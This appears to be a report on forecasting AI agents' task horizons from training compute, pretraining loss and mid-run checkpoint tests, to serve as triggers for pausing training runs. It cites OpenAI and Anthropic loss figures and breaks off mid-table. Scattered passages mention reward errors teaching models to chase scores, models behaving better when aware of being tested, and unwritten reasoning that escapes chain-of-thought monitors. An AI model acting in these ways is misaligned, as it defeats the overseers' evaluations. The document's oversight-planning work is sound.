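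$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε = 1 − *p* is the error rate per step. A model that errs on 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that errs on 0.5% has a horizon of 138. An improvement of half a percentage point, barely visible on a test of single steps, doubles the length of the task. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, complete the argument. Error rates typically fall as a power of compute, so the horizon, which is inversely proportional to the error rate, rises as the same power.

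The argument gives the right shape for the relationship between compute and horizon, but the wrong exponent. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under the usual scaling law for pretraining, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. Doubling the horizon would then take the same increase, which implies an exponent of 0.15, a third of the one measured in Llama and Qwen. One possible reason for the gap is that the calculation treats every word or part of a word as a step that must be exactly right, whereas real work can be done in many acceptable ways and leaves room to fix mistakes.

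Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions behind their formula with a deliberately easy task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than small ones, which supports the link between size and horizon.

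But the error rate rose as the task went on, partly because a model makes more mistakes when its context already contains its own earlier mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but reasoning models did not. A change in training method can therefore change the horizon by altering how errors build up, and a forecast based on size would miss this.

METR's data also depart from a constant error rate, under which the 80% horizon would always be 32% of the 50% horizon. The measured ratio is closer to 20%. A fixed ratio would explain why METR finds the same growth rate at both success levels, which Ududec (2025) lists as a puzzle in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*. Ududec, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, fitted a more flexible version in which the accumulated risk of failure rises as a power of task length. This version accounted for similarities between AI models that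 METR's curve leaves unexplained, but not for similar patterns among the tasks.

### How forecasts of agent benchmarks turned out

In February 2025, researchers compared six ways of forecasting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some predicted a score directly from training compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. After trying the methods on past data for 38 language models, the researchers forecast frontier agents' scores in two steps. They used release date to predict a chess-style rating based on human judgments, then used that rating to predict the benchmark score. The final forecast did not use training compute.

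One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that engineers have confirmed are solvable. The researchers expected the best agents to score 90% around March 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic listed scores of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April, according to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), an article on Anthropic's report about the model. The forecast was right to within about a month, although scores barely moved over the winter and then jumped.

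The forecast for general-purpose agents with only a simple scaffold did much worse. It gave 54% for the start of 2026 and did not reach 90% until January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a public leaderboard, shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026 with the deliberately minimal Mini-SWE-agent scaffold, so the forecast was at least 16 months too slow. Developers had probably trained models to do much of what elaborate scaffolds used to do, and data from older models could not reflect that change.

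People forecasting by judgment did reasonably well on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025 with an actual score of 81%. The forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. These scores cannot exceed 100%, so predicting them is an easier test than predicting a horizon, which has no upper limit.

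### Applying the exponent to one planned run

For a run of ordinary size, the compute model gives the same forecast as the trend line, because researchers usually estimate the growth of *A* from the horizon growth left after subtracting compute's share. A lower γ therefore raises the estimate of algorithmic progress and leaves the total unchanged.

The exponent matters when a run departs from the trend in compute. If a planned run will use *R* times the compute that the trend implies for its date, the forecast becomes

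$$Y_{\text{run}} = Y_{\text{trend}} \times R^{\gamma}$$

Suppose the trend line gives 60 hours for the month in which the run will end, and the developer plans to use ten times the usual compute. With γ = 0.45, the forecast is 170 hours, about a working month. With γ = 0.74, it is around 330 hours. An operator with a trigger at one month would have reason to intervene under either forecast, but not under the trend line alone. At three times the usual compute, the forecasts are about 99 and 135 hours.

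The formula treats everything except compute as typical for the date. Any company about to make an unusually large run may also have unusual algorithms, and estimates of ordinary algorithmic progress already vary widely:

| Source | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Study from 2024, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | – | 2 to 6 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 times |
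| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |

Most of the uncertainty in the last row comes from the compute exponent. The Llama 2 data imply a fourfold gain per year, and the Llama 3.1 data imply a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that algorithmic progress alone would triple the horizon each year, and their low and high cases give factors of about 1.4 and 6. So if the last comparable model is a year old, the forecast has a wide interval even when planned compute is known exactly.

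These are also averages over several years and many companies, while a forecast for one run needs the value of *A* for one company's new recipe. A list of the improvements in that recipe would be of limited help, because gains measured separately may not multiply when combined. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed known improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much extra compute each removal required. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain.

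Gundlach and colleagues also found that some gains depend on the size of the run, which undermines the separation of *A* from *C*. They compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. They extrapolated that the move to Transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct. A similar breakthrough could look minor in a developer's small trial runs but have a large effect in the full run. However, their models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and the improvements to Transformers since 2017 that they tested showed little sign of depending on scale.

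### Post-training compute and the gap to frontier models

The planned number of training operations is of little use for forecasting a horizon unless it includes post-training and gives post-training's share of the total. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training V3, so the two models share their pretraining. In the running-total task, V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn when it had to answer directly, while R1 completed more than 100. Some of that gain comes from the text R1 writes while it works, which uses compute during the test that is not included in any count of training operations.

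Counting operations may also understate the effort that goes into reinforcement learning. One commenter on the forum post estimates, based on assumptions about hardware and model design, that chips generating text for this stage would run at about 12% of their capacity, compared with 40% in pretraining. At those rates, if a company split its chip time equally between the two stages, reinforcement learning would account for less than a quarter of the recorded operations. An operator could avoid this problem by asking for chip-hours as well as operations for each stage.

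Public data can't fill the gap. When the forum post appeared, Epoch AI had no compute estimates for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4, the reasoning models that would have been most useful for the fit. The exponents from Llama and Qwen come from models made before developers used large-scale reinforcement learning, and there is no good reason to assume that adding compute to reinforcement learning has the same effect as adding it to pretraining.

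Those models are also small by current standards. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, came from one of the biggest training runs in the world at the time. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, one in December 2026 uses about 45 times as much compute. The conversion by Ho and colleagues gives a horizon of about seven minutes for GPT-4o, a 2024 model of similar ability. A horizon of one working month is more than 1,400 times as long, a much larger increase than the one in compute.

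A forecast over that distance could err in either direction. The downward bend in the Llama and Qwen data would make a straight-line forecast too high, but if long tasks split into parts that models can do separately, as Cotra suggests, it would be too low. Measurements from a series of recent models trained with the same recipe, including the same reinforcement learning, could narrow the range. Developers train such series in their trial runs, so an agreement could require them to report the results.

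## Reading pretraining loss before and during a run

A forecast based on planned compute has to assume how good the developer's new methods are, and that assumption is its weakest part. Pretraining loss reduces the need for that assumption, because it falls whenever better data or algorithms improve the model's predictions of unseen text, even if compute stays the same. It is also the earliest measurement a developer can get. The developer can forecast it before a pretraining run and measure it at any point during the run, without giving the model any tasks.

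Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An engineer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The engineer repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a held-out text, takes the negative logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

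$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *q* is the probability that the model gives token *xᵢ* after reading the tokens before it. Researchers call *L* the loss, the cross-entropy or the log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 37%, which rises to 47% at 0.76.

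### Forecasting loss from trial runs

Within one training recipe, loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. A common formula for this scaling law is

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

*C* is the training compute. *E* is the floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, since no model can predict text perfectly. The constants *a* and *b* determine how far a model's loss is above the floor and how quickly more compute narrows the gap. Developers train several small models, fit *E*, *a* and *b* to the results, and extend the curve to the large run.

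Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three trial runs uses ten times the compute of the one before, and that they end with losses of 1.000, 0.920 and 0.856. The second drop is 80% of the first. If that ratio holds for each further tenfold increase, the floor, meaning the level that loss approaches as compute grows, is 0.60, and a run with 100 times the compute of the largest trial should reach 0.764. If the engineers had measured 0.922 for the middle run instead of 0.920, the forecast for the large run would be 0.753, but the floor would be 0.49. A tiny error in one trial run can therefore greatly change the estimated floor while hardly changing the forecast for the next model.

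During pretraining, the developer can compare the actual loss with the forecast each week. A loss well below the forecast is an early warning that the model will be better than planned. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) towards the end of pretraining, which makes the loss drop. A mid-run reading is therefore higher than the final loss, and the developer should compare it with readings from the same point in earlier runs.

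### OpenAI's figures and its proposal for common limits

Companies rarely publish their pretraining losses, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model with major mathematical results. A news report on the essay, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), links the successive drops first to fluent conversation, later to expert-level cybersecurity and most recently to results on open problems in mathematics.

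Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that today's tests may not cover them. He also expects that by then the main methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will have become more aware of being tested or trained.

Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Stanciuc points out that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be.

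*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Losses are hard to compare across companies, have no direct connection to tests on which a company could act, and leave out progress made after pretraining. The floor on loss is also unknown. Larsen and his co-authors aren't very worried about the unknown floor or the missing connection to tests, because those bear on when to slow down and they think there is already good reason to do so. But the missing connection is serious for a horizon trigger, because an operator whose danger level is a working month cannot use a limit of 0.70 without knowing which horizon it implies.

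### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

METR analysed the new figures two days after Pachocki released them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The 机器之心 article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly four to ten times.

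The difference between the two rates matters a lot for a halt. According to 机器之心, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, a successor would enter Pachocki's window in two and a half months and reach its lower end in four. At the older rate, it would take about a year and a half to enter the window.

gw explains the break as catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, which appeared at about the time of the break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once engineers had solved the earlier problems, they could apply all that research and also use computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the fast rate should fade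 once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Another possibility is that AI has begun to speed up the research behind pretraining. If so, the fast rate could continue or rise. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. METR's earlier finding that AI probably drove much of Anthropic's recent progress makes this plausible at OpenAI too, but we can't separate AI's contribution from a backlog of human work using the loss figures alone.

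The break could also come partly from the measurement. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code, which it admits is small (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. If recent models trained on more code, they would predict OpenAI's code better without improving as much at everything else. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but does not rule it out. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens probably doesn't explain the break, because the known change came with GPT-4o, almost two years before the break.

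Training data can make a large difference. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports small experiments that combined training recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, compared with 3.7-fold for better recipes. OpenAI's curve compares losses on a fixed text between models that learned from different data. Patel and Han judged their models by benchmark scores instead, because comparisons of that kind are not fair.

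Anthropic's losses offer a partial check on gw's explanation. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki by publishing the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). 机器之心 reports that loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures imply that loss fell by about 0.018 a year up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.025 a year after it, a much milder acceleration than OpenAI's. This favours gw's explanation, because a two-year setback at OpenAI would not have affected Anthropic. But loss for Anthropic's three unreleased models fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, about twice as fast as for the released ones, so a sharper break in the trend may have begun at Anthropic too.

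### Models with the same loss and very different abilities

Loss depends only on pretraining, so reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its recorded loss. Kaplan's first objection to a limit on loss is that it doesn't account for these gains. Lorica cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

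The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives both numbers for several models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
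| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' pretraining losses are in different units, so only models from the same company can be compared in that column. The scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one.

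The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is even more striking in task horizons. Ho and colleagues' conversion from other benchmarks gives an estimate of about seven minutes for GPT-4o, while METR measured about 110 minutes for o3. The horizon grew roughly 16-fold while the loss changed by 0.002. No plausible error in the estimate would remove so large a difference.

Ranking models by loss can put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a loss limit set between the two would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Anthropic's August model also had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and a slightly lower score.

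*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, a news article (Faisal, 2026), quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one. An operator may therefore have enough reason to stop a run if the loss is very low, because the model will probably be strong whatever happens in post-training. But a moderate loss is no reason to let a run continue, since post-training could still make the model much more capable.

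Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a cap on loss would leave. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They range in size from eight billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the losses of their pretrained versions himself and fitted a linear formula:

$$\text{score} = c_0 + c_1 L + c_2 t$$

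Here *L* is the pretrained model's log-perplexity, *t* is the release date of the finished model, and the score is its result on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient *c*₂ is therefore the yearly gain among models with the same loss, which came to 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

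If the same holds elsewhere, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Suppose that the logarithm of the task horizon rises linearly with the index and that horizons double every four months without a cap. Under a cap, they would double about every eight months, so they would still roughly triple in a year. Across Ivanov's interval, the increase over that year ranges from a doubling to nearly fivefold.

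Ivanov is unsure whether his 52% estimate applies to closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He is least sure that it would hold under a cap, when companies could improve models only through post-training and extra computation at the time of use. They would put more money and researchers into both, so 52% could be much too low. The estimate also covers only 18 months. Restricting the analysis to one company's models changes the result more than his other checks do, although 52% stays within the error bars of every check.

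### Comparing losses across companies

The figures for Anthropic's best model (0.225) and OpenAI's model (0.732) are not directly comparable, because each company uses its own sample of text and its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that two equally capable models can have very different losses because of their tokenizers alone.

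Loss per token can't be compared directly between models that use different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,500. If the first model has an average loss of 0.90 per token and the second has 0.60, the total is 900 for both. They predict the passage equally well, although the second looks a third better per token. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A per-token limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look much closer to it.

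The correction is simple. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text, which is the same for every model, gives

$$L_{\text{byte}} = \frac{n_{\text{tokens}}}{n_{\text{bytes}}} \times L_{\text{token}}$$

Ivanov normalized his losses so that they did not depend on the tokenizer. Several OpenAI staff members responded to objections like Davidmanheim's by saying that an adjustment would not be hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim accepts that the wording allows for an adjustment, but thinks that people who propose a common rule should make it fair themselves instead of leaving rivals to explain why it is unfair.

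A shared text would solve more of the problem. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble one for all frontier companies. The choice of text might matter less than Ord fears, since Ivanov got similar results from web text, code and a mixture of other material. All of it dated from after the models' training data ended, so none could have memorized it. This result supports a shared test for open models, but a company that knew a legal limit depended on the test would have a new reason to do badly on it.

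### Raising the loss without weakening the model

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how a company could make a capable model score badly on perplexity. The company could train the model never to output the letter Z. The model would then assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, making its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this, but subtler versions might be much harder to recognize.

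Some changes that raise the loss could be made for innocent reasons. According to 机器之心, Kaplan describes several, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, or generating text by diffusion, which refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time. A mismatch between the formats of the test and training text would also raise the loss. None of these necessarily harms the model's performance after reinforcement learning.

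A more accurate model can have a higher loss, because loss also depends on how confident the model is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose one model chooses correctly between two options 80% of the time and is always 80% confident. Its loss is 0.50. Another chooses correctly 85% of the time but is always 99% confident, and its loss is 0.70 because confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The second model makes fewer errors, but a loss threshold of 0.60 would classify it as less advanced.

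Kaplan's second objection is that companies would have little to lose by raising the loss, since customers don't pay for a low loss and staff don't depend on one. By contrast, a company could make a finished model look weak on a capability index only by selling a worse product or by cheating, and auditors would be more likely to catch the cheating.

Davidmanheim partly disagrees. He thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, though a company could easily sabotage its result on a known text. Larsen and colleagues would have competent auditors read the pretraining code and inspect the data. The auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect that someone would notice flagrant gaming and that the parties could then amend the standard. They are less confident about borderline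 cases, such as a company that switches to predicting several tokens at once, because it may be unclear whether that counts as gaming.

### How companies might respond to a limit on loss

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would encourage companies to use much more reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the limit would not apply. He thinks this could be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores or behave badly in other ways.

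As evidence, Kaplan compares four models that went through post-training at the same time. 机器之心 reports their scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger pretrained models scored better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which could have improved its behaviour.

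The opposite risk is that better pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make them harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without a written chain of thought. Kaplan acknowledges this but answers that the models used as monitors would improve too. Only four models provide direct evidence for his side, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

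Larsen and colleagues argue that unless a cap also limited research, companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they were not allowed to use at full scale. Someone could leak or steal these methods. If the parties lifted the cap or a company broke it, developers using the methods could catch up very quickly and perhaps return close to the original trend. An operator would then see a jump in horizons that the trend line had not predicted.

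They don't think this makes the cap harmful overall. Almost every way of slowing AI builds up something unused, and a temporary delay is a net loss only if the later burst does more damage than the extra time prevents. A cap that still allowed post-training would build up somewhat less than a cap on all capabilities. They would favour the proposal much more if it also restricted progress in pretraining algorithms.

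They conclude that a cap on perplexity would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap. The history of o3 fits that possibility, although Ivanov's estimate suggests that better pretraining still accounts for around half of the progress.

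Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. 机器之心 summarizes other strong points in its favor: loss puts broad ability into one number, does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, is available before reinforcement learning begins, and can warn of abilities for which nobody has yet written a test. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning but base limits on three other measurements: a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two require a model that has had at least some post-training, so his alternative gives up much of the lead time that loss provides.

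### The missing map from loss to task horizon

The closest thing to a theoretical map predates these proposals. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains an approach by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that converts loss into the length of text for which a model can pass as human. In simplified form, an ideal judge who reads a model's output gains evidence at an average rate of *L* − *E* per token, the distance between the model's loss and the floor. If the judge needs a total amount of evidence *K* to be sure, the model survives for about

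$$n = \frac{K}{L-E}$$

tokens. Halving the distance to the floor doubles the length. Liu combined the approach with a scaling law and estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

The formula predicts task horizons badly. From o3 to the GPT-6 Astra models, the horizon rose 22-fold, from 110 minutes to about 40 hours, while the loss fell from 0.902 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. For the formula to give a 22-fold rise, the floor would have to be about 0.754, but OpenAI's internal model already has a lower loss than that. The mismatch is not surprising, because a model can solve a problem without sounding human, and much of the gain in horizons came from reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out.

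The timing of past accelerations is further evidence against any fixed conversion between loss and horizon. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index and in METR's horizons to 2024, when OpenAI's loss was falling by only about 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. In early 2026 the loss began to fall seven times as fast, but horizons kept doubling about every three and a half months. According to 机器之心, METR also found no acceleration of comparable size in the Epoch index.

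The loss correction by Whitfill and colleagues for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 suggests that loss predicts horizons better when the training recipe stays the same, but those models are small and came before large-scale reinforcement learning.

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of a frontier model's task horizon based on its pretraining loss and then checked it against the finished model. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's uncertainty about the 0.68 to 0.70 window is consistent with that. To make usable predictions of horizon from loss, developers would need to record both for a series of models with the same post-training, then publish a prediction for the next model before testing it.

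## Testing checkpoints while a run is under way

There is no reliable way to convert loss to task horizon, so an operator who wants to know what a half-trained model can do has to give it tasks. Engineers save checkpoints mainly to restart training after a hardware failure, but anyone with access can copy one and test it. An unfinished model usually does much worse than the finished one will, so its measured horizon underestimates the finished model's, by an amount that depends on how the developer prepares the copy.

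### From a saved checkpoint to a decision

The operator first chooses when to test. Test points based on compute are easy to check because the developer can count operations as they accumulate, but they don't account for better algorithms. Test points based on loss do, but they have the same measurement and gaming problems as any limit on loss. Fixed dates suit outside evaluators, who have to plan their staff's time, and testing on regular dates also detects gains from post-training.

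Compute grows in proportion to time on a fixed number of chips. A developer that tests at every doubling of compute during a 120-day pretraining run would test on days 15, 30 and 60, then not again until the end. Testing at equal time intervals would allow more tests late in the run, when the model is most likely to reach the trigger.

At each testing point, the developer saves a checkpoint and prepares a copy that can use tools. An evaluator then tests the copy as it would a finished model, which takes METR at least one to two weeks. Testing later checkpoints from the same run should be faster because the access controls and scaffold are already in place.

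Two checkpoints of one run tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, so the difference between their horizons is easier to measure than either horizon alone. But according to METR's January note, *Time horizon limitations* (2026), error bars are only "a bit smaller" for such comparisons, and it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. If the compute exponent is 0.45, doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. A single pair of tests can easily miss that much growth, so the operator should fit one line through all the checkpoints.

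Very early checkpoints can mislead in the other direction, because a model needs little improvement to cross the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes.

The decision depends on the horizon that the model will have when training ends. A simple estimate is

$$Y_{\text{final}} = K \times Y_{\text{test}} \times \left(\frac{C_{\text{final}}}{C_{\text{test}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

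*Y*<sub>test</sub> is the horizon of the test copy, *C*<sub>test</sub> and *C*<sub>final</sub> are the pretraining compute at the checkpoint and at the end of the run, and γ is the compute exponent. *K* corrects for the preparation that the finished model will get and the test copy did not. The developer knows both compute figures, and γ is roughly known, but *K* could be anything from just over 1 to more than 10. The operator stops the run if the upper end of the interval for *Y*<sub>final</sub> crosses the trigger.

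### Why a raw checkpoint looks weak

Engineers keep the learning rate high until near the end of pretraining. The large adjustments help the network learn quickly but also keep it from settling, because each batch of text pushes it some way off the best solution. Performance improves when engineers lower the rate, so a checkpoint from the middle of the run lacks that improvement.

A checkpoint taken during a run has had no post-training, so it only continues text. Given a bug report, it may write a second bug report instead of fixing the bug. It may have learned a lot about programming and still fail nearly every task in METR's collection.

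Open models show how large these effects can be. The Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from throughout the training of its OLMo 2 models. At the end of the main pretraining stage, which used roughly four trillion tokens, the seven-billion-parameter model solved about 24% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The institute then lowered the learning rate to zero over a final stage of only 50 billion tokens, which it ran three times, averaging the results. The score rose to about 67%. The text in the final stage also contained much more mathematics, so the lower learning rate accounts for only part of the gain.

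Ending training with high-quality mathematics and code may help stronger models less. Meta found that this raised the GSM8K score of its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 24% but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. A correction for this gain that is based on small models could therefore be much too large for a frontier run.

The clearest case in post-training is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained version of V3. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute used at 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), or only 3.75% of V3's pretraining compute. An evaluator who tested only the pretrained model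 would have missed most of this ability.

None of these results is a task horizon. Pythia, a family of open models made for studying training, includes 154 checkpoints of each model, but the largest model has only 12 billion parameters and is far too weak for tasks that take people hours. Nobody appears to have published task horizons for a strong model's checkpoints throughout pretraining.

### Finishing a copy early

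The remedy is to finish training a copy of the model early. The developer copies a checkpoint from the main run, trains the copy for a limited number of further steps while lowering its learning rate, gives it a short post-training and passes it to the evaluator. The main run can continue from the same checkpoint at its high learning rate.

Hägele and colleagues (2024) tested the first half of this method in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. They trained small models at a constant learning rate, then lowered the rate over the last 10 to 20% of the steps. The results matched those of the usual schedule, in which the rate falls gradually through the whole run. Researchers can therefore take several nearly finished models from one long run instead of training each one separately.

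Suppose pretraining takes 120 days and the developer branches off on day 60. If the developer lowers the learning rate over a tenth as many steps as the run has taken so far, the branch would occupy the whole cluster for six days and use 5% of the pretraining compute. Branches on days 48, 72 and 96 would together use 18%. A final stage as short as one of OLMo 2's would use closer to 1% per branch, though nobody knows whether that is long enough for a frontier model.

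Running the test on fewer chips delays the result. On a tenth of the cluster, the branch from day 60 would take 60 days and finish just as the main run ended. To get a result in time to act on it, the developer has to give the test a large share of the cluster for several days, and an agreement would probably have to reserve that share in advance.

Even a well-made branch lacks the rest of the pretraining text and most of the planned post-training. This can matter most for the best training methods. When Khatri and colleagues let a model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but ended up performing better, and larger batches of problems had a similar effect. A short branch would stop before those advantages appeared.

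A developer can estimate *K* from its previous model by giving an old checkpoint the same short treatment and comparing its horizon with that of the finished model. The ratio of the two horizons, after allowing for the pretraining that remained, is a measured value of *K*. That value applies to the new model only if post-training stays about the same size. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, so a value taken from o1 would have been badly out of date for o3.

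### Extending the curve of reinforcement learning

Once reinforcement learning is well under way, a checkpoint can act as an agent, so an evaluator can test it with little preparation. The developer also records how often the model succeeds at its training problems, and can extrapolate this success rate to the planned end of the stage.

Khatri and colleagues carried out the most detailed public test of such forecasts. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. To the average success rate *R* they fitted an S-shaped curve:

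$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, *R*₀ is the success rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling the model approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the fits were more stable without them. They then fitted the curve to the early part of a run and continued training to see whether the forecast held.

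| Run | Fitted on data up to | Forecast checked up to |
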